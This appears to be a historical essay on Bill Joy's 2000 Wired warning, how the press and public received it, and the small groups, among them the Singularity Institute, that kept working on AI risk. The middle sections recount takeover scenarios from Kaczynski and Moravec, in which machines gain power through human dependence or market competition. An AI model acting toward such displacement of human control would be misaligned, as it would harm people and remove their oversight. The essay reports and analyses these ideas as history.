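# Bill Joy's warning of 2000 and the small groups that kept working on AI risk

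## Bill Joy's essay and the groups already at work in 2000

AI risk is the danger that very capable artificial intelligence systems will escape human control or replace humanity. Governments, universities and the companies that build such systems now pay people to work on it, but almost nobody did in 2000. The April issue of *Wired* that year included "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms) could end the human species. The essay made national news, but no organization grew out of it. A few little-known groups went on arguing about intelligent machines. In July, one of these groups set up the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

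There are four competing explanations for why AI risk lasted as an issue. One is that the small groups kept working on it. Another is that famous scientists and executives took it up from 2014 onward. A third is that Joy's warning led nowhere because of the remedy he proposed. The last is that nothing anyone wrote mattered much until AI improved. Joy's essay is a useful test of all four because he started with nearly every advantage a person giving a warning could want, and because two of his three subjects were not AI.

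### A warning from inside the industry

Joy was forty-five. As a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, he had led the design of Berkeley Unix, a version of the Unix operating system that became the standard in universities because, as Dixon recounted in *Manifest Technology* (2000), anyone could get the code and improve it. He co-founded Sun in 1982, became its chief scientist in 1998 and helped to develop the Java programming language. In 1997 President Clinton appointed him co-chairman of a committee that advised the White House on computing research, according to the biographical note in Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy*. He had given up the chair before the essay came out. The committee's letter to Clinton in February 2000 named two other co-chairmen and listed Joy as an ordinary member (President's Information Technology Advisory Committee, 2000).

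The essay made news mostly because of Joy's career, as his contemporaries remarked within days. Markoff (2000), who reported the essay in the *New York Times*, observed that such warnings had typically come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. Garreau (2000), in *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction*, had made the same point in the *Washington Post* a day earlier, writing that Joy had invented much of the technology he was criticizing. Garreau also quoted the internet pioneer Stewart Brand, who called Joy "the adult in the room". Postrel, in *Joy, to the World*, dismissed the essay as childish but called its author a "techno-celebrity of the first order". Cisler (2000), a subscriber to the nettime mailing list, recommended the essay for Joy's credentials in *Bill Joy on the threats of technology*, adding that others had already said the same things.

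### The hotel bar, Kaczynski and Moravec

Joy dated his alarm to the autumn of 1998. After a technology conference at Lake Tahoe, he was sitting in a hotel bar with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness. The inventor Ray Kurzweil joined them. Kurzweil held that technology was accelerating so fast that people would merge with robots. Searle answered that this could not happen, because robots could not be conscious. Joy had always considered sentient robots science fiction, and it unsettled him to hear an engineer he respected describe them as a near-term possibility. Kurzweil (2001) also recalled the evening in *The 21st Century*, and had expected his quarrel with Searle to be the controversial part.

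Kurzweil gave Joy part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and Joy reprinted a long passage from it. The writer supposes that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people can. People must then either let the machines make their own decisions or keep control of them. If they let the machines decide, they drift into accepting all the machines' decisions without meaning to hand over power, because society grows so complicated and the machines decide so much better than people do. Eventually, switching the machines off would amount to suicide. If people keep control, a tiny elite controls the large systems and no longer needs anyone else's labor. The elite may exterminate everybody else, use propaganda to lower the birth rate, or keep people contented like domestic animals.

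Readers of Kurzweil's book learn only when they turn the page that the passage is by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called the crimes murderous but, as Markoff reported, still "saw some merit in the reasoning". Kaczynski was an awkward source for Joy to cite, but the passage is the essay's fullest statement of the problem of controlling intelligent machines.

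The roboticist Hans Moravec gave Joy a different picture, in which robots displace humans through competition. In his book *Robot*, Moravec wrote that biological species almost never survive an encounter with a superior competitor. His example was South America's marsupials, nearly all of which died out after placental mammals arrived from the north. He argued that robot industries in a free market would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live. Governments might delay this by taxing the robot industries and passing laws that required them to be "nice", but Moravec expected the machines to succeed humanity eventually and was not much troubled by this. Joy, who was troubled, said in an interview for Salon's *Killjoy* (2000) that human evolution had long been cultural rather than genetic. People had designed constitutions and safety nets to counter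 the results of a purely Darwinian contest, and he thought they could make a choice about robots too.

### A million times the power by 2030

Joy's warning was urgent because of how soon he expected computers to become powerful enough. He had assumed that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would reach physical limits around 2010. Progress in molecular electronics, in which single atoms and molecules replace printed transistors, persuaded him that it would continue for another thirty years, and that by 2030 ordinary computers would be a million times as powerful as those of 2000. That is about twenty doublings, or one every eighteen months.

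Whether that is enough for a mind depends on what one thinks a brain does. Kurzweil estimated that it performs 20 million billion calculations a second, based on a hundred billion neurons with about a thousand connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. By Dixon's figures, a personal computer in 2000 managed roughly a billion operations a second. A machine a million times faster would reach a twentieth of Kurzweil's estimate, which he thought was on the high side.

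The hardware side of the argument is therefore consistent, given its assumptions. The software side is weak, because Joy did not explain how anyone would write the program. He inferred from the computing power that someone might build an intelligent robot by 2030, and that it was then only a small step to a robot species able to make evolved copies of itself. His own experience might have made him doubt this, since he had struggled all his career to build reliable software and believed that engineers overrate their ability to design things. He concluded instead that the robots would arrive and would not turn out as their makers hoped.

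### Self-replication, and where intelligent machines fit

Joy grouped the technologies he feared as GNR, for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, with machine intelligence included under robotics. He argued that the products of all three could copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, an engineered organism or tiny machine that copies itself can do harm far beyond the scale of the original act. In Walker's interview he compared this to influenza, which takes over a body to make more influenza, and he told Garreau that recalling such a thing would be about as easy as eradicating all the mosquitoes.

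His second claim was that small groups or single people could use GNR technologies to do great harm, because the technologies would need little more than information and a computer. In the essay he called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons had needed large plants, rare materials or specialized knowledge. Joy called this "the great advantage" of the older weapons when he first set out his argument in public, in a short talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in October 1999. The Academy later printed the talk as Joy (2000), in *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*.

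Joy gave Salon a fuller list of reasons the new technologies were harder to regulate than nuclear ones. They were advancing very fast, self-replication amplified the acts of individuals, and a release into the environment might be impossible to undo. They were commercial rather than military and would make a great deal of money. Anyone with a fast enough personal computer could do the design work. They blurred the line between machines and living things, and their effects were too powerful for anyone to foresee in detail.

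This reasoning applies best to genetics, where Joy feared a "white plague", a designed disease that spreads widely and kills selectively. The term comes from a Frank Herbert novel. The field was already well advanced. Joy noted that the US Department of Agriculture had approved about 50 engineered crops for unlimited release.

For nanotechnology, Joy relied on the engineer Eric Drexler, who had proposed building objects atom by atom with tiny programmable machines called assemblers. Joy thought the breakthrough needed to make assemblers was quite likely within twenty years. The fear, known as gray goo, is that self-copying assemblers could escape and consume the living world. Joy judged destructive nanomachines far easier to make than useful ones, so here too a single careless or malicious act might cause a catastrophe.

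Intelligent machines fit the pattern badly. Someone has to release a plague or gray goo, whether deliberately or by accident. In the futures that Joy took from Kaczynski and Moravec, nobody has to do anything wrong. People come to depend on machines that work very well, or lose to them in the market, and the machines come from a whole industry rather than one person's computer. Self-replication matters much less in these futures than the machines being better than people at everything. Joy did tell Walker that a robot able to replicate would resemble a wild species, such as a rabbit, but the danger in that comparison comes from reproduction rather than intelligence.

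Joy seems not to have settled on who would cause a disaster. He spoke to Garreau of "one crazy person doing something very bad", and he told Salon that commercial companies did not worry him. But in the Walker interview he worried less about a megalomaniac than about a normal business venture causing a disaster nobody had foreseen.

Only a small share of the essay, which Garreau put at 24 magazine pages, deals with the control of AI: the Kaczynski passage, the extracts from Moravec and a few paragraphs on robotics. Genetics and nanotechnology have their own sections, the story of the atomic scientists fills a long stretch of the middle, and much of the rest is autobiography or a search for ethical guidance. The share was even smaller in the 1999 talk: one sentence on artificial intelligences that exceed our own, and allusions to Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* and the Borg of *Star Trek*. None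 of the seven differences Joy listed for Salon concerns what a machine would be trying to achieve. He also didn't ask how a designer might build an intelligent machine that went on doing what people wanted, the question around which the field of AI safety later grew. Max More, the philosopher who led the Extropy Institute, complained in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) that Joy cited only Moravec on runaway machine intelligence, and that Moravec's view was the most frightening available.

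### Why relinquishment

Joy considered two other responses to the danger before proposing his own. One, which some serious people had proposed, was to move beyond Earth as fast as possible. Joy asked who would take responsibility for the great majority left behind, and he thought the dangerous technologies could travel with the colonists or reach them later.

The other idea was defense. Drexler had suggested an active shield of nanomachines that would destroy dangerous replicators, like an immune system for the biosphere. Joy replied that a shield strong enough to work would itself be dangerous, because it could attack the life it was meant to protect, as in an autoimmune disease. He thought that shields against engineered organisms and robots would run into similar trouble, and that nobody could build them in time anyway. In the Walker interview he made the general point that an attacker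 needs only one virus to get through, while a defender has to stop every virus, including those nobody has seen yet.

Joy saw relinquishment as the remaining option. He wanted people to hold back the most dangerous technologies, which meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Governments routinely restrict dangerous products, but Joy's proposal was radical because he also wanted some of the research to stop.

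Joy's precedent was biological weapons, which the United States had given up unilaterally. International treaties on biological and then chemical weapons followed. Joy explained the American decision as self-interest, because such weapons took enormous effort to create but were easy to duplicate, so a country that developed them was in effect working for its future enemies. This reasoning applies quite well to GNR, but the circumstances are less similar, since by Joy's own account these were commercial technologies that would create great wealth, and biological weapons were not profitable.

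Joy accepted that a ban would need verification on an unprecedented scale, including in the laboratories of private companies with secrets to protect. Scientists and engineers would therefore have to police themselves under a strong code of conduct modeled on the Hippocratic oath, and be ready to blow the whistle even if they suffered for it. He had not settled the details. He suggested to Salon that some patents could go unpublished, so that a firm could own its work on a virus without teaching others how to make one, but conceded in the same answer that this might make things worse and sounded like Kafka. He said that many of these dangers had no technical fix. Kurzweil, who shared much of Joy's picture of the future, called his prescription unworkable and "basically totalitarian".

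### What Joy said he would do next

The essay ends with modest plans. Joy hoped to take part in a "much larger discussion" among people from many backgrounds. He had already raised the issues twice at events of the Aspen Institute, a forum for policy discussion. He had also asked the American Academy of Arts and Sciences to add them to what it was already doing with the Pugwash Conferences, the meetings on arms control that scientists have held since 1957. He wrote that Pugwash had begun about fifteen years too late, and he did not want to repeat the delay. According to the Academy's *Governance of Innovation in the Biosciences*, the Academy held meetings in 2000 and 2001, and its working group concentrated on biotechnology.

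All of these were proposals for conversations hosted by existing institutions. Joy did not propose a new organization, fund or research program, and he named nobody who would be responsible for the matter a year later. In the Walker interview he said that society lacked the institutional mechanisms and would have to develop new ones, but he did not describe any. When Garreau asked how he personally would stop the progression he feared, Joy began to talk about Sun's record as an ethical innovator, then gave up, saying, "We are tool builders. I'm trailing off here."

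### The groups already at work

Several groups had been discussing these dangers for years. Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in 1986, when his book *Engines of Creation* was published, to promote molecular nanotechnology and to plan for its misuse and accidents. Joy had attended one of its conferences in 1989. The Extropy Institute grew out of a magazine that started in 1988, and its members wanted to use technology to overcome aging and other human limits. More wrote that they had also addressed the danger of unfriendly AI, and that Joy had never been in touch with them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer not yet twenty, started an offshoot of their email list in April 1999. His announcement, *LIST* (1999), mentioned a complaint that the parent list gave too little attention to what to do now. In February 2000 he started another offshoot, SL4, short for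 "shock level 4", for people who were not fazed by the most extreme ideas about future technology. One early member recalled in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that its main topic was machine intelligence, particularly whether an intelligent machine would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous. The list was small and rather odd. When a subscriber posted Garreau's article there on the day it appeared, one reply came from the head of a software company, who recommended his own firm's technology as the answer. In July 2000 Yudkowsky and two backers founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

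### How to tell whether an issue has lasted

Joy and these groups differed in prominence, persistence and organizational follow-through. *Prominence* is a person's standing with the press and the profession before giving a warning. Joy had a great deal and Yudkowsky had none. *Persistence* is the same group's continued work on one issue over years, whatever attention it gets. *Organizational follow-through* means creating or funding a body with people, money and a task to act on the warning. Prominence alone does not predict the other two, because a famous person may well create or fund such a body, and an obscure one may write a single article and go back to other work.

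It is harder to tell whether an issue has lasted than whether a warning made the news. Signs that an issue has lasted include surviving organizations devoted to it, paid posts, a literature in which writers answer one another, laws, and surveys that find the public concerned. Any one of these can mislead on its own. The Foresight Institute still operates with a paid staff, but that staff now includes a manager for an AI site in Berlin, and the institute's survival does not show that anyone still worries about gray goo. An issue may also last even if a particular warning contributed nothing. To credit Joy with a legacy, one has to trace a post, a law or a program back to him.

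By these signs, AI risk barely counted as an issue in the summer of 2000. There was an email list, a few books by writers who mostly looked forward to intelligent machines, and an institute that was a few weeks old.

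## How the essay was received and what Joy did next

Garreau's report on Joy's warning ran in the *Washington Post* on Sunday, March 12, 2000. Markoff's ran in the *New York Times* the next morning, the day the April *Wired* went on sale. Joy had given both reporters telephone interviews. People who mention the episode now tend to describe it, somewhat inaccurately, as a brief media splash or a one-off.

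### The first week

Joy himself seems to have started the comparison between his essay and Albert Einstein's letter of 1939, which alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb. He told Garreau that he meant the essay to recall the letter. The *Times* of London reported that people were comparing the two, Wired's *Rants & Raves* (2000) repeated this above the readers' letters in July, and Dixon made the same comparison in October.

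Comparing Joy's essay to Einstein's letter was generous. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt, the one man who could act on the letter, and told him what to do. Roosevelt soon appointed a committee on uranium. Joy addressed everybody, and when Garreau asked Joy how he personally would stop the trend, he trailed off.

Joy told Garreau that some people would feel free to dismiss him because the great computer failure that many had feared for January 1, 2000 had not happened. He also told Markoff he doubted that anyone could rein in commercial development, even though his essay asked people to do that. Markoff noticed that Joy had just written a more optimistic cover article, "Digital Wonders", for the March 6 issue of *Fortune*. Joy explained that the *Fortune* article was about the computer industry's short-term concerns, while the essay was about long-term forces that would be harder to control.

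Markoff asked two well-known technologists for their views. Danny Hillis, who had founded an early supercomputer company, said that very few people in the field looked at the whole picture as Joy had. Nathan Myhrvold, on leave as Microsoft's chief technology officer, was unimpressed. He said that people had made apocalyptic predictions for as long as there had been technology, and that they usually claimed the next generation was the really different and scary one.

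Joy made seven broadcast appearances over five days in the week the magazine went on sale, according to *Sun Rises Over Aspen's Bill Joy*, a short item about Coloradans in the news. He appeared on the cable channels CNN, Fox News and CNBC, the talk shows *Good Morning America* and *Charlie Rose*, NPR radio and Canadian television.

The trade press was more skeptical about the robots. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* called the essay a landmark and "well worth reading", and complained that sensationalists had seized on the quotation from the Unabomber. But the writer was very cynical about whether a robotic world was possible "in our lifetimes, if at all", and cited the relative failure of artificial intelligence as a reason for doubt. The article also suggested that somebody might one day prove that no machine could be more intelligent than its inventor.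 Informed readers in 2000 found machine intelligence the easiest of Joy's three subjects to dismiss, and the same doubt came up again over the next few months.

### A symposium on robots

On April 1 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter held a public symposium at Stanford University called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Joy was on the panel with Kurzweil, Moravec, the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, the computer scientists John Holland and John Koza, the astronomer Frank Drake and Kevin Kelly of *Wired*. Hofstadter admitted that he had invited nobody from the anti-technology movement, which left Joy to represent that side alone.

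The panelists disagreed good-naturedly about two things. The first was how soon machines might match human intelligence. Kurzweil and Moravec expected it within decades because computers were getting faster at an accelerating rate. Holland thought a theory was missing. He compared machine intelligence to fusion power, on which governments had spent billions over five decades without getting very far because the science was not good enough. The second was relinquishment. Merkle and Moravec opposed it, with some support from Kurzweil, and Koza partly took Joy's side.

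Joy talked mainly about disease. He argued that people would soon be able to engineer extremely virulent pathogens in a basement, and that if only a few of the world's many disturbed people did so, everyone was doomed. He described ancient and medieval plagues. He cited arms-control treaties as a model for relinquishment but gave no details, and he briefly suggested holding companies strictly liable for dangerous technologies. One listener understood him to put the chance of human extinction at 30 to 50 percent.

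The audience had come to hear about intelligent machines, and this was as good a chance as Joy would get to explain why they might be dangerous. He used it to talk about germs, the danger he found most pressing. The audience heard about robots mostly from Kurzweil and Moravec, who looked forward to them.

### Silicon Valley's reaction

Four days later, Chaudhry (2000) reported for Wired News, in *Valley to Bill Joy*, that Silicon Valley was "not impressed". Her evidence was thin, because the skeptical researchers she quoted, Moravec, Merkle and Koza, had all just sat on the panel with Joy, and Moravec worked in Pittsburgh, not Silicon Valley. Moravec told her that people would turn into robots and that this was "both inevitable and desirable". Koza complained that scientists had been through all these issues in the early 1990s.

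Joy agreed with her conclusion, though. "There has not been a broad outpouring of concern within the industry," he told her, adding that ordinary people seemed better able to get the point. The fatalistic attitude that it was all going to happen anyway bothered him most, and he was gloomy about changing it. He said the only thing in our favor was that the danger lay in the future, and that people were not very good at reacting to things that had not happened yet.

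Jennifer Cobb, a theologian who had worked in the industry for twenty years, gave Chaudhry a simpler explanation. She said Silicon Valley cared about building companies that could go public as fast as possible. Joy came to much the same view, and said in a talk at Stanford in April 2001 that the industry had responded so little because his essay appeared at the peak of the rush to go public.

The technology boom can explain only a few weeks of the industry's silence about Joy's essay. The Nasdaq index of technology shares peaked on March 10, 2000, three days before the magazine went on sale, and by the middle of April it had lost about a third of its value. People in the industry may have been too busy making money to listen at first, but they still did not take the subject up after the fall. Perhaps people whose companies were failing had even less patience for a warning about 2030. Joy's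 standing in the industry got him attention from reporters but very little from his peers.

### Eighty-five letters

*Wired*'s readers responded much more warmly. The July issue gave about ten pages to 85 responses, according to *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a message to a mailing list whose members had a low opinion of Joy. Its writer had expected the magazine's readers to "rake Joy over the coals", as the list had done, and was disappointed that most were generally favorable. That disappointment makes the judgment more credible. Still, the magazine's editors chose which letters to print, and they had an interest in their own cover story. In the introduction, they claimed that members of Congress and President Clinton's inner circle had joined the discussion, but named nobody.

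Most of the praise was for raising the subject. The novelist Bruce Sterling was pleased that a technologist was having his moral crisis before the disaster, since J. Robert Oppenheimer had his only after the atomic bomb. Two Nobel laureates wrote in support. The chemist Harold Kroto wanted continuing education for policymakers and the public, and the physicist Mel Schwartz wanted "a far-ranging discussion". Sun's chief executive, Scott McNealy, said that Joy had a habit of predicting the future and that maybe everyone should think more about the issues. Hardly any of these letters endorsed relinquishment. Gregory Stock, who directed a program on medicine and technology at UCLA, found the essay "long on hand-wringing" and short on practical ideas.

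Several of the readers who wrote about intelligent machines were not worried about them. Rich Gold, a research manager at Xerox PARC, thought society should treat genetic engineering as about as dangerous as plutonium, but robots seemed "less worrisome" to him. Michael Lyons, a corporate lawyer, argued that if a virus killed everyone tomorrow, biological evolution would continue but the evolution of computers would stop, so people were still in control of it. Jim Davies made the best technical point in a short letter, later reprinted in his *Letters to the Editor*. Joy had inferred smart robots from the computing power expected by 2030, but Davies replied that much of the most advanced AI research did not even strain existing computers, and that the bottleneck was understanding intelligence. Davies had found the weak step in Joy's argument, and in 2000 his objection was a reasonable ground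 for thinking the danger remote.

According to *Wired*'s editors, readers had also proposed conferences and offered "their time and money" to help spread the word. Any readers who did make such offers had nowhere to send the money. The magazine set up an email address for people who wanted updates, but Joy had no office, fund or staff that volunteers could turn to. Ervin Kreutter, who described himself as an independent researcher, praised the magazine for its courage and warned that it would "take more than words to make a difference".

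### The year that followed

Dixon reported that by early October Joy was writing a follow-up article or giving a public talk at least once a week. On October 11 he was due to give a lecture, "Science and Safety in the Information Age", at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, the first in a year-long public series on information technology. A talk he gave at about this time at Polytechnic University in Brooklyn drew 350 people, according to *Whiz warns of high-tech dangers* (2006), a news report that a blogger later reposted. He told them that the same technology that created wealth also gave people the power to do anything, and that "not all things you can do are good".

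Joy also argued in print. In its November/December issue, *The Sciences* published letters about an article by the nanotechnology writer Robert Freitas, including one from Joy (Joy, Seeman and colleagues (2000), in *Say Ah!*). The Los Angeles chapter of Physicians for Social Responsibility, a group best known for opposing nuclear weapons, gave him its Caldicott Award for 2000. That November, the media magazine *Brill's Content* put him on its list of influential people. The list led Kilty to read the essay, more than half a year after it appeared, and to write a point-by-point rebuttal, *Bill Joy's Fears* (2000).

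In the winter of 2001 a programming course at the University of Washington gave its students excerpts from Joy's essay and some of the letters. Early that year Grace Cathedral in San Francisco held a forum, co-sponsored by a program of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, on how genomics, robotics and nanotechnology might together affect humanity's future. The news report that circulated under the heading *Re: Bill Joy again* credited Joy with raising one of the great questions of the age, namely whether people would curtail individual rights to protect society from technologies that might kill them. On March 26, 2001 CreativePro's *Notes from the Epicenter*, a column for graphic designers, was still disputing the "now infamous" essay. The columnist hoped for robots like Data, the benevolent android in *Star Trek*.

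"Brief media splash" therefore describes the week of March 13 well, but not the whole year. National television moved on quickly, but lecture series, teachers, churches and columnists kept discussing the essay until at least the spring of 2001, a long time for a magazine article. Joy had ended the essay by hoping for a much larger discussion, and he got one. But somebody has to keep supplying a discussion like that with new material, and all of these later events were still about the same article from April 2000. The obvious successor to it was a book.

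### The book he did not publish

In *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, a December 2003 interview for *Wired* (Reiss, 2003), Joy said that he had finished two manuscripts of the book. The first was a wake-up call, which he said was "obviously not the book we need anymore". The second was prescriptive, but he was not satisfied with his prescriptions. He was holding off because "you don't get two shots at something like this".

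The September 11 attacks explain much of what happened to the first manuscript. Joy told Reiss that his biggest worry in 2000 had been that people weren't paying attention. He said the attacks had changed that, although he wasn't sure people had learned the right lessons. By 2002, much of the American government was worried that small groups could use technology to kill on a large scale, so a book warning of this would have added little. But the attacks did not make people more worried about artificial intelligence, which Joy had also warned about.

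Joy's trouble with the second manuscript went back to the essay. He conceded to Reiss that the most interesting criticisms of the essay had been about what needed to be done, but said he had chosen not to include a set of solutions because it would have made the essay less striking. He was probably right, since he appeared on radio and television seven times in a week to discuss his warning, while hardly anyone noticed the short list of suggestions he published shortly after the essay as an opinion article in the *Washington Post*. He wished the article had received more attention.

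By 2003 his ideas about a remedy had changed little. He still wanted scientists to police themselves under an oath and international organizations to take the lead in promoting ethical conduct. He had become more interested in financial incentives. He said that investors kept funding genomics, nanotechnology and robotics "because they don't have to pay the bill" if something goes wrong, and that markets don't price in catastrophes. Asked what would make scientists accept limits, he answered, "catastrophe". He did not expect even the discussion to start before a really big accident. Someone who believes that has little reason to publish a book of prescriptions beforehand or to found an organization.

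Joy told Reiss that he stood by everything he had written, with two reservations. The title was *Wired*'s, not his, and he wished that people reading the essay on the web could tell more easily when he was speaking and when he was quoting someone else, such as the Unabomber. In passing, though, he gave a very different forecast for computers from the one in the essay. He said that conventional silicon had at least a decade left, enough for a hundredfold gain in performance, or perhaps a thousandfold with better algorithms, and that Moore's law might cease to hold around 2014. In the essay he had assumed that it would hold until 2030, but neither he nor Reiss mentioned the difference. Joy was talking about when he might retire, so it would be unfair to treat the remark as a considered retraction. But if he meant it, intelligent robots were much further off than the essay had suggested.

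### From Sun to clean energy

Joy had left Sun that September after twenty-one years. A passage in the essay, which Garreau quoted, makes his departure look like an act of conscience. Joy wrote that he had always believed more reliable software would make the world safer, but that if he came to believe the opposite he would be "morally obligated to stop this work", and that he could imagine such a day coming.

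Joy did not give that as his reason for leaving Sun in 2003. He told Reiss that he tried to work on things that wouldn't happen unless he did them, and that being at Sun did not help with all of them. He was still enthusiastic about the good software people could write for faster machines. He gave a fuller account eight years later in *Oral History of Bill Joy* (Bochannek, 2011), an interview for the Computer History Museum. He said that his small research group in Colorado had drifted apart from the company. When the downturn hit in 2000, he had thought it more severe than McNealy did and would have laid off more people. He felt that Sun was running too many projects with too little money. (By late 2003, Sun's shares had lost 95 percent of their peak value in 2000.) He had also grown interested in energy efficiency and sustainability and wanted to do something about them.

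After the essay, Joy worked as an investor. He had co-founded a venture capital firm, HighBAR Ventures, with two Sun colleagues in 1999, and in January 2005 he became a partner at Kleiner Perkins, one of the best-known firms in Silicon Valley, according to Edge's *Bill Joy*. He worked mainly on clean energy there, but also on defenses against pandemics. He told Bochannek in 2011 that the firm had invested in 50 or 60 sustainability companies, after looking at thousands of ideas a year, and was trying to build all of them into businesses. He hoped this would be the best work he had ever done.

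Joy gave dozens of talks, published follow-up articles and wrote two unpublished books over more than three years, so the second common description, that the warning was a one-off, is literally false. A more useful definition of a *one-off warning* is a public warning whose author founds, funds or joins no lasting body devoted to it, and Joy's warning fits that definition. He had the means to start such a body. He was rich, had co-founded a company that grew to some thirty thousand employees, and then spent years choosing founders and helping them build organizations. After 2003 he showed both persistence and organizational follow-through, but he applied them to energy.

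Joy had hoped that two institutions, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences and the Aspen Institute, would take the matter up. The Academy's executive officer, Leslie Berlowitz, wrote in the July letters pages that it planned "serious studies" of the issues he had raised. The working group that followed kept mainly to biotechnology, so even there intelligent machines received little attention. Joy told Bochannek that the essay had grown out of his work at Aspen on a global poverty initiative, where he came upon "a story that needed to be told again". He also said that his son had taken a seminar at Aspen, but did not mention any work the institute had done on the essay's subject.

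### How he saw it later

In the same interview Joy described the essay as a warning about "a small number of individuals doing terrorism". He said thousands of people were working on that problem after September 11, which came shortly after the essay appeared. When Bochannek asked whether his fears had come true, Joy talked about the Fukushima reactors, which had been out of control for three weeks, and about how much worse an engineered virus would be. Climate change had become almost more pressing to him than the dangers in the essay. He did not mention robots or machine intelligence, although the essay's title and its longest quotation were about them.

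Joy said he had stopped because he could work on solutions to climate change, whereas the dangers in the essay called for policy work to stop what most people regarded as abstract threats. Policy, he said, was "something I'm not very good at and is also depressing". This explanation is modest and probably true. It also suggests that Joy thought a person could either persuade governments and professions to restrain a dangerous technology or go and build something else. A third option was to do technical research on making the technology safe. Hardly anyone was doing that for intelligent machines in 2000, and Joy did not propose it in his essay.

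Joy's public tone had softened too. At a TED conference some years after the essay, he spoke about technologies that inspired him as well as ones that worried him. Singularity Weblog's *Bill Joy At TED* summarized his new message as "proceed with caution". The blogger had tried and failed to interview him. People who looked forward to intelligent machines still read his essay. Reynolds (2010), in *The futures that don't need us, that didn't happen*, noted that it was the only cautionary work on the reading list for that August's Singularity Summit, which the Singularity Institute had started.

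By the time the journalist Steven Levy interviewed Joy for the online magazine Backchannel in the 2010s, the danger of AI had become a public controversy. Afflictor's blog page *Bill Joy* reprints the interview. Joy thought Google was ahead in AI. He said that a very big computer was "kind of like a time warp", and that a rich company could give Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind laboratory, perhaps $500 million a year of computer time to do things that a phone might do ten years later. In 2000 he had treated such growth in computing power as a reason for alarm, but in the interview he described it as an investor might.

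Levy then asked Joy whether AI was a threat to humanity. "Funny, I wrote about that a long time ago," Joy said. He said the really dangerous technology was now genetic, because the gene-editing tool CRISPR was almost shockingly powerful and its products could be contagious. AI clearly had dangers too, he said, but he was at a distance from them. "I don't know how to slow the thing down," he said, so he had decided to create things people needed instead of trying to prevent what threatened them, since he was better at inventing than at lobbying.

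Joy still thought that acting on the danger would mean slowing the technology down. He saw the problem as he had in 2000 but had given up on the remedy, which left him with nothing to do about it.

Joy has since returned to AI as an investor and adviser. A student group at Berkeley, where he had arrived as a graduate student in 1975, hosted him for a talk on computing from 1975 to 2025 "and beyond", and 259 people attended. The announcement, CSGE's *50 Years of Advancements*, said Joy would share some thoughts on managing technology, climate change and especially the future of scientific and AI computing. The note about the speaker listed Berkeley Unix, Sun, the *Wired* essay and his years at Kleiner Perkins. It gave his current interest as Nodra.AI, an AI company in which he was an investor and unpaid adviser.

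## The case for persistence: what the small groups did after 2000

By the spring of 2001, the lecture series, churches and columnists that had taken up Joy's essay had nearly stopped discussing it. On April 8, in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, Yudkowsky (2001) told an email list that the Singularity Institute had become a public charity and could now take donations by check or PayPal. Presumably hardly anyone outside the list noticed. People who credit persistence with keeping AI risk alive as an issue think this paperwork mattered more in the end than Joy's week on television.

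### How steady work could keep an issue alive

The case for persistence starts from the fact that public attention comes in short bursts, which nobody can schedule and which do little by themselves. When *Wired*'s readers offered time and money in 2000, they found nobody to take it. A group that keeps working between bursts has its arguments ready, in a form that newcomers can find. It hears objections and answers them, so its arguments should improve over time. It recruits a few people a year, and some of them start groups of their own. It also has a bank account, so it can accept a large donation if a rich person takes an interest.

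Well before Joy's warning, the sociologists Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) proposed a theory of why some problems become famous while others, just as bad, do not. *The rise and fall of social problems* treats public attention as a scarce resource. Problems compete for it in arenas such as newspapers, legislatures and foundations, each with a limited "carrying capacity", because a newspaper has only so many columns and a committee only so many days for hearings. Success in one arena tends to spread because people in each arena watch the others. But a problem also needs sustained drama, and audiences get tired of the same story, so its promoters have to keep redefining it.

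This competition produces a hierarchy of problems. Geels and Penna (2015), quoted in the blog post *Celebrity status*, place a few celebrity problems at the top. Below these, in their account, are a larger number that get some attention and that communities of professionals, activists and interest groups work to keep alive. Most problems stay at the margins. Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991), in *AIDS in the 1980s*, observed that such theories mainly describe the first brief burst of coverage, not how an issue stays in the news. The case for persistence is an attempt to explain the latter.

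However, the theory supports the case less than it first seems to. The communities in the middle of the hierarchy sustain problems that already have some public attention, which does not show that such people can win attention for a problem that has little. Hilgartner and Bosk described a competition in which most problems remain marginal, even though many of them also have devoted promoters.

### An institute for building an AI

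Brian Atkins, Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute on July 27, 2000, to build AI rather than to warn people about it. The purpose on its tax form was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", wording it kept through 2006, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a record of the institute's history. "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for a machine whose goals are reliably good for people.

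In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a notice for the Foresight Institute's readers, Yudkowsky said that the Singularity Institute's long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity", meaning to create intelligence greater than our own. It would do this by building a "seed AI", a program able to understand and rewrite itself, which would become the first machine to surpass people. The Singularity Institute was also starting to persuade other AI projects to take friendliness seriously. *Yudkowsky* (2005), an encyclopedia entry that a blogger copied in November 2005, still listed broader public discussion as a secondary goal.

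Yudkowsky's views were changing too. According to Timelines, he realized between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. The early subscriber who remembered him arguing on the SL4 list that intelligent machines would be dangerous by default was presumably thinking of the later part of that period. So when Joy's essay came out, Joy was already frightened, though he had no theory of AI risk, while the founder of what became the most persistent group may not yet have believed in that risk in its present form.

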